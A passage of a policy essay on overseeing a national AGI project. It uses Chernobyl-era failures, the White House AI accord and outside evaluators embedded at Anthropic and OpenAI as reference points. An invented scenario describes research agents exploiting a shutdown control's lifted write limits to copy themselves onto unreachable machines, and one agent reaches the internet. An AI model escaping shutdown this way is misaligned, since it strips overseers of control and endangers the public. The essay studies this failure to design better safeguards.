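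The division that studies rivals would be separate from the teams building AGI, so that nobody could exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. It would also plan for crises such as stolen weights, a threat of war or an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. Treaty research would take place at an Energy Department laboratory, where its staff would need less strict clearances. The plan for automated research would cap how much AI systems could speed up the work. If they made it thirty times faster, people might need thirty times as many hours to review it.

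### What the design leaves out

Most of this structure is internal to the project. Both teams belong to it, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that auditors judge formal dissents by employees. A report of a dangerous ability would go to both teams, the Board and selected executive branch officials, but not to Congress. She also expects some oversight from inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, though she doubts their technical knowledge.

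The design deals well with the Soviet habit of keeping warnings from the people who needed them, but only for people who work in the project. It also provides a regulator that can say no. It does much less about blame and concealment. None of its seven features covers who investigates an accident, who keeps the evidence, or what officials must tell the victims. If the Board found a danger serious enough for a long pause, the United States would disclose the pause to China, ideally with evidence that China could verify, and start negotiating a treaty. The American public would have no similar right to be told.

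Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that she does not address the concentration of power that a government project would create. She limits the Board to questions of technical safety, partly to keep it from gaining too much power. But a model could pass all four checkpoints and then help a President spy on political opponents, and the Board would have no authority over that use. She lists "internal power grabs" among the crises to plan for, and mentions emergency shutdowns and military intervention as responses. Neither would work if the President were the one grabbing power, because the President commands the military.

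### The White House accord

Private AI companies have accepted some outside scrutiny, which a government takeover might end. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems.
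2. An internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord is voluntary. It does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. The signatories agreed only that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include many of the same principles, according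 to Crowell & Moring.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the signatories met officials from Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Each also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord sets no penalty for missing these deadlines.

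### What the embedded evaluators may publish

Anthropic has gone furthest. In October it gave six people from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can black out information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

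Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things. The other two requirements are enough access and the freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Some of Anthropic's evaluators lack that freedom, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of the company's latest risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks the legal authority that bank examiners have.

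METR, which was already reviewing Anthropic's work under an earlier agreement, published two results on November 5. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and includes a table describing what is missing. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disputes a judgment by the company. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The Soviet experts who disagreed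 with the official account of Chernobyl in 1986 had no way to publish anything like this.

OpenAI's version is weaker. On November 16 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, the trial-and-error stage of training, and will set its own priorities within the access it gets. Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but that these terms fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman,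 promised in September.

Nationalization would put these agreements at risk. METR's staff would need clearances, and the government would decide what they could publish. Officials could classify the fact that they had removed something, whereas Anthropic cannot hide its removals. A law setting up a national project should therefore preserve evaluators' right to always tell the public when secrecy has affected a finding. It should also let someone outside the project choose the evaluators.

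### Hypothetical: a shutdown control that fails as the rods did

This case and its numbers are invented. A government project has adopted Hastings-Woodhouse's design, and the whistleblower law for intelligence employees covers its staff. Thousands of copies of a model work as research agents in an isolated data center while a larger model is in training. When an operator presses the shutdown control, every agent gets thirty seconds to save its work. During that time, the control lifts the usual limits on where agents may write files.

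Hundreds of drills have gone well. Then an engineer reviewing the records notices two drills in which the storage was nearly full. In both, a few agents used the lifted limits to copy themselves onto machines the control does not reach, and kept working there. She recreates the conditions, and it happens again in seven of twenty trials.

Chernobyl's control rods had the same kind of fault, which appeared only when operators had withdrawn nearly all of them. According to INSAG's second report, engineers had measured the effect at the Ignalina plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected the rods by 1986, apparently because the designers thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

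Suppose first that every office is staffed. On day 0 the engineer asks the designated colleague to pause the training run and the agents. Storage is nearly full that morning, so pressing the shutdown control could cause the escape she fears. Staff first have to withdraw the agents' permissions by hand, which takes three hours, though the technical side of pausing a run would usually be as uncomplicated as Hastings-Woodhouse says. The audit and risk-monitoring teams have the engineer's written explanation within the hour, and the five Board members have it by evening. She also files a complaint with the inspector general and confirms that she wants Congress to see it.

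On day 1 the auditors repeat her trials and get similar results. The engineer who designed the control argues that the storage rarely fills up. On day 3 a dissent panel from outside both engineers' chains of command decides that she is right. The next day the auditors find that a team in another compartment uses the same control, and warn it. On day 8 the Board votes to continue the pause until a new control has passed tests with full storage. The inspector general finds the complaint credible on day 14, the last day the law allows, and the agency head takes the full seven days to forward it, so Congress hears on day 21. By day 35 the engineers have a control that cuts off the agents' permissions before warning them to stop, and the Board votes four to one to resume the project, which has lost five weeks.

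Suppose that the President has dismissed the inspector general and that the Board has one member left. The engineer can still pause the work on day 0, because she needs only her colleague's help, and the auditors still confirm the fault on day 1. But the Board lacks a quorum, so it cannot vote. Hastings-Woodhouse gives it the final decision on resuming and does not say who decides in that case. On day 2 the director's lawyers advise him that nobody has the authority to extend the pause, so he restarts everything. He also orders the operators to keep the storage below 80 percent. Like Chernobyl's operators, who had an unexplained rule about control rods, they are not told why, because they are not cleared for the compartment that holds the explanation.

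On day 3 the dissent panel agrees that the fault is real but thinks the new order is enough. Its members are auditors, and the director can replace them. On day 14 the acting inspector general, who came from another agency and has not been read in to the compartment, reports that he cannot tell whether the complaint is credible. The engineer may now go to the committees directly, but only after she receives security directions, and she is still waiting because there is no deadline for issuing them.

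On day 60 a large experiment fills the storage overnight. An operator sees agents behaving strangely and presses the shutdown control. Several agents copy themselves to a machine that receives software updates from outside, and from there one reaches the internet. In the first report, the director blames the operator for exceeding the 80 percent limit. The engineer's complaint is still on hold pending security directions. If it takes as long as the 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard did, the committees will receive it on day 257.

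The pause was the only protection that still worked while the offices were vacant, and it lasted two days. The law should therefore keep a credible pause in force until a quorum of the Board votes to end it, however long the seats stay vacant. The engineer's complaint should also go to the committees on day 0, and the inspector general's assessment should follow. Congress could name a stand-in for the inspector general in advance and clear that person for every compartment.

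Embedded evaluators could help with the remaining gap. With the access METR has at Anthropic, they would probably hear about the fault on day 0 or day 1. Under the terms Apollo accepted at OpenAI, they could not publish the engineer's account without official confirmation, but they could rerun her trials and publish their own results. In a classified project they could publish neither, so the law should let them take the results straight to Congress.

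### Objections to overseeing a secret project

Security officials would say that every board member, auditor and evaluator is one more person for China to recruit or hack. Anthropic's redactions suggest that this concern has some basis. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended them, arguing that publishing what was speeding up the company's research would show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

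But overseers can read secrets without publishing them, and there need not be many overseers. METR's team at Anthropic has six members, who work without access to the model's architecture. Aschenbrenner expects a national project to have a few hundred core researchers, so a few dozen overseers would add some risk of a leak but would not be the main source of it. Klaus Fuchs, one of the most damaging spies in the Manhattan Project, was one of its physicists, though this is weak evidence about overseers because the project had hardly any. Information about a faulty shutdown control would do little to help a rival build AGI, although a saboteur could exploit the fault until engineers fixed it.

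Another objection is that pauses would lose the race. If China were a few weeks behind, the five weeks in the hypothetical case could matter a great deal. However, a government may misjudge the race. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later thought inaccurate estimates of the German and Soviet programs had made them less cautious. She also sees an advantage in a single project, which could apply one set of limits without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. It is also doubtful that an AGI system would give its owners an advantage over anyone if they could not reliably shut it down.

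A President might still decide that the danger from China was greater. Her design lets him order a halt but does not let him overrule one. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he could probably dismiss the Board members who voted for the halt. A better design would let him overrule the Board openly, with a signed order that states the known danger and goes to the congressional committees the same day, so that if he signed it, he could not later blame an operator.

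A Chinese agent on the technical staff, or an employee who opposed the project, could also abuse the pause by inventing a danger to stop a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour. She also considers letting staff only make requests for a pause, which the internal teams would quickly review. Whether that is safe depends on how fast a model could get out of control. Some people think it could happen within hours or even minutes, a possibility she calls speculative but not thoroughly rebutted.

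The immediate pause seems the better choice. A false alarm would stop work for about an hour and leave a record with the employee's name on it, and anyone who raised several would attract attention. A saboteur with the same access could do more harm by quietly corrupting the training data. The designated colleague is a more serious weakness, because that person could refuse a genuine request or be a saboteur. She suggests rotating the job among senior staff, but having a second person on duty would help more. Keeping the pause in force until the Board votes would also let a saboteur delay work for longer when Board seats are empty, so the auditors should have to confirm within a day that the evidence is genuine.

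The last objection is that secrecy makes any national AGI project too dangerous to start. People who make this objection can cite the Soviet program at Sverdlovsk, the releases at Hanford, and the years it took to correct the NSA's reports to a secret court. They can also argue that a government in a hurry would probably start training before it appointed overseers. The nuclear safety board was created more than forty years after the first plants, and an emergency AGI project could be finished before the Senate confirmed any board members.

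Companies also keep secrets, although the public learned of the Hugging Face attack within days. The objection seems right about a project that begins before its Board has a quorum, its inspector general has access and its outside evaluators have started work. If Congress required all three before the first training run, the project would be less dangerous, though this would not help against a President who ignored the law.

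The table sets the main Soviet failures against the safeguards a national project could use.

| Soviet failure | Safeguard | What defeats it | What would harden it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials kept warnings from the people who needed them | Engineers can report to the Board, the inspector general and Congress | Compartments, or security directions that never arrive | Complaints reach the committees on the first day |
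| The reactor industry had no independent regulator | An expert board with binding votes | Empty seats, dismissals or compliant members | No large training run without a quorum, and a Senate willing to reject nominees |
| Nobody outside could stop dangerous work | Any technical employee can pause a run | The director restarts it | A credible pause lasts until the Board votes |
| Courts blamed subordinates | An accident inquiry independent of the project | Deleted logs, or a story the director controls | An outside custodian keeps copies of logs and approvals |
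| Officials lied about accidents | Embedded evaluators and a duty to warn victims | Redaction, classification or a cover story | Evaluators may announce any redaction, and giving a false cause is a crime |
| The government denied that its weapons program existed | A law that names the project and its director | A second project under another name | Inspectors may follow the work to any site or contractor |
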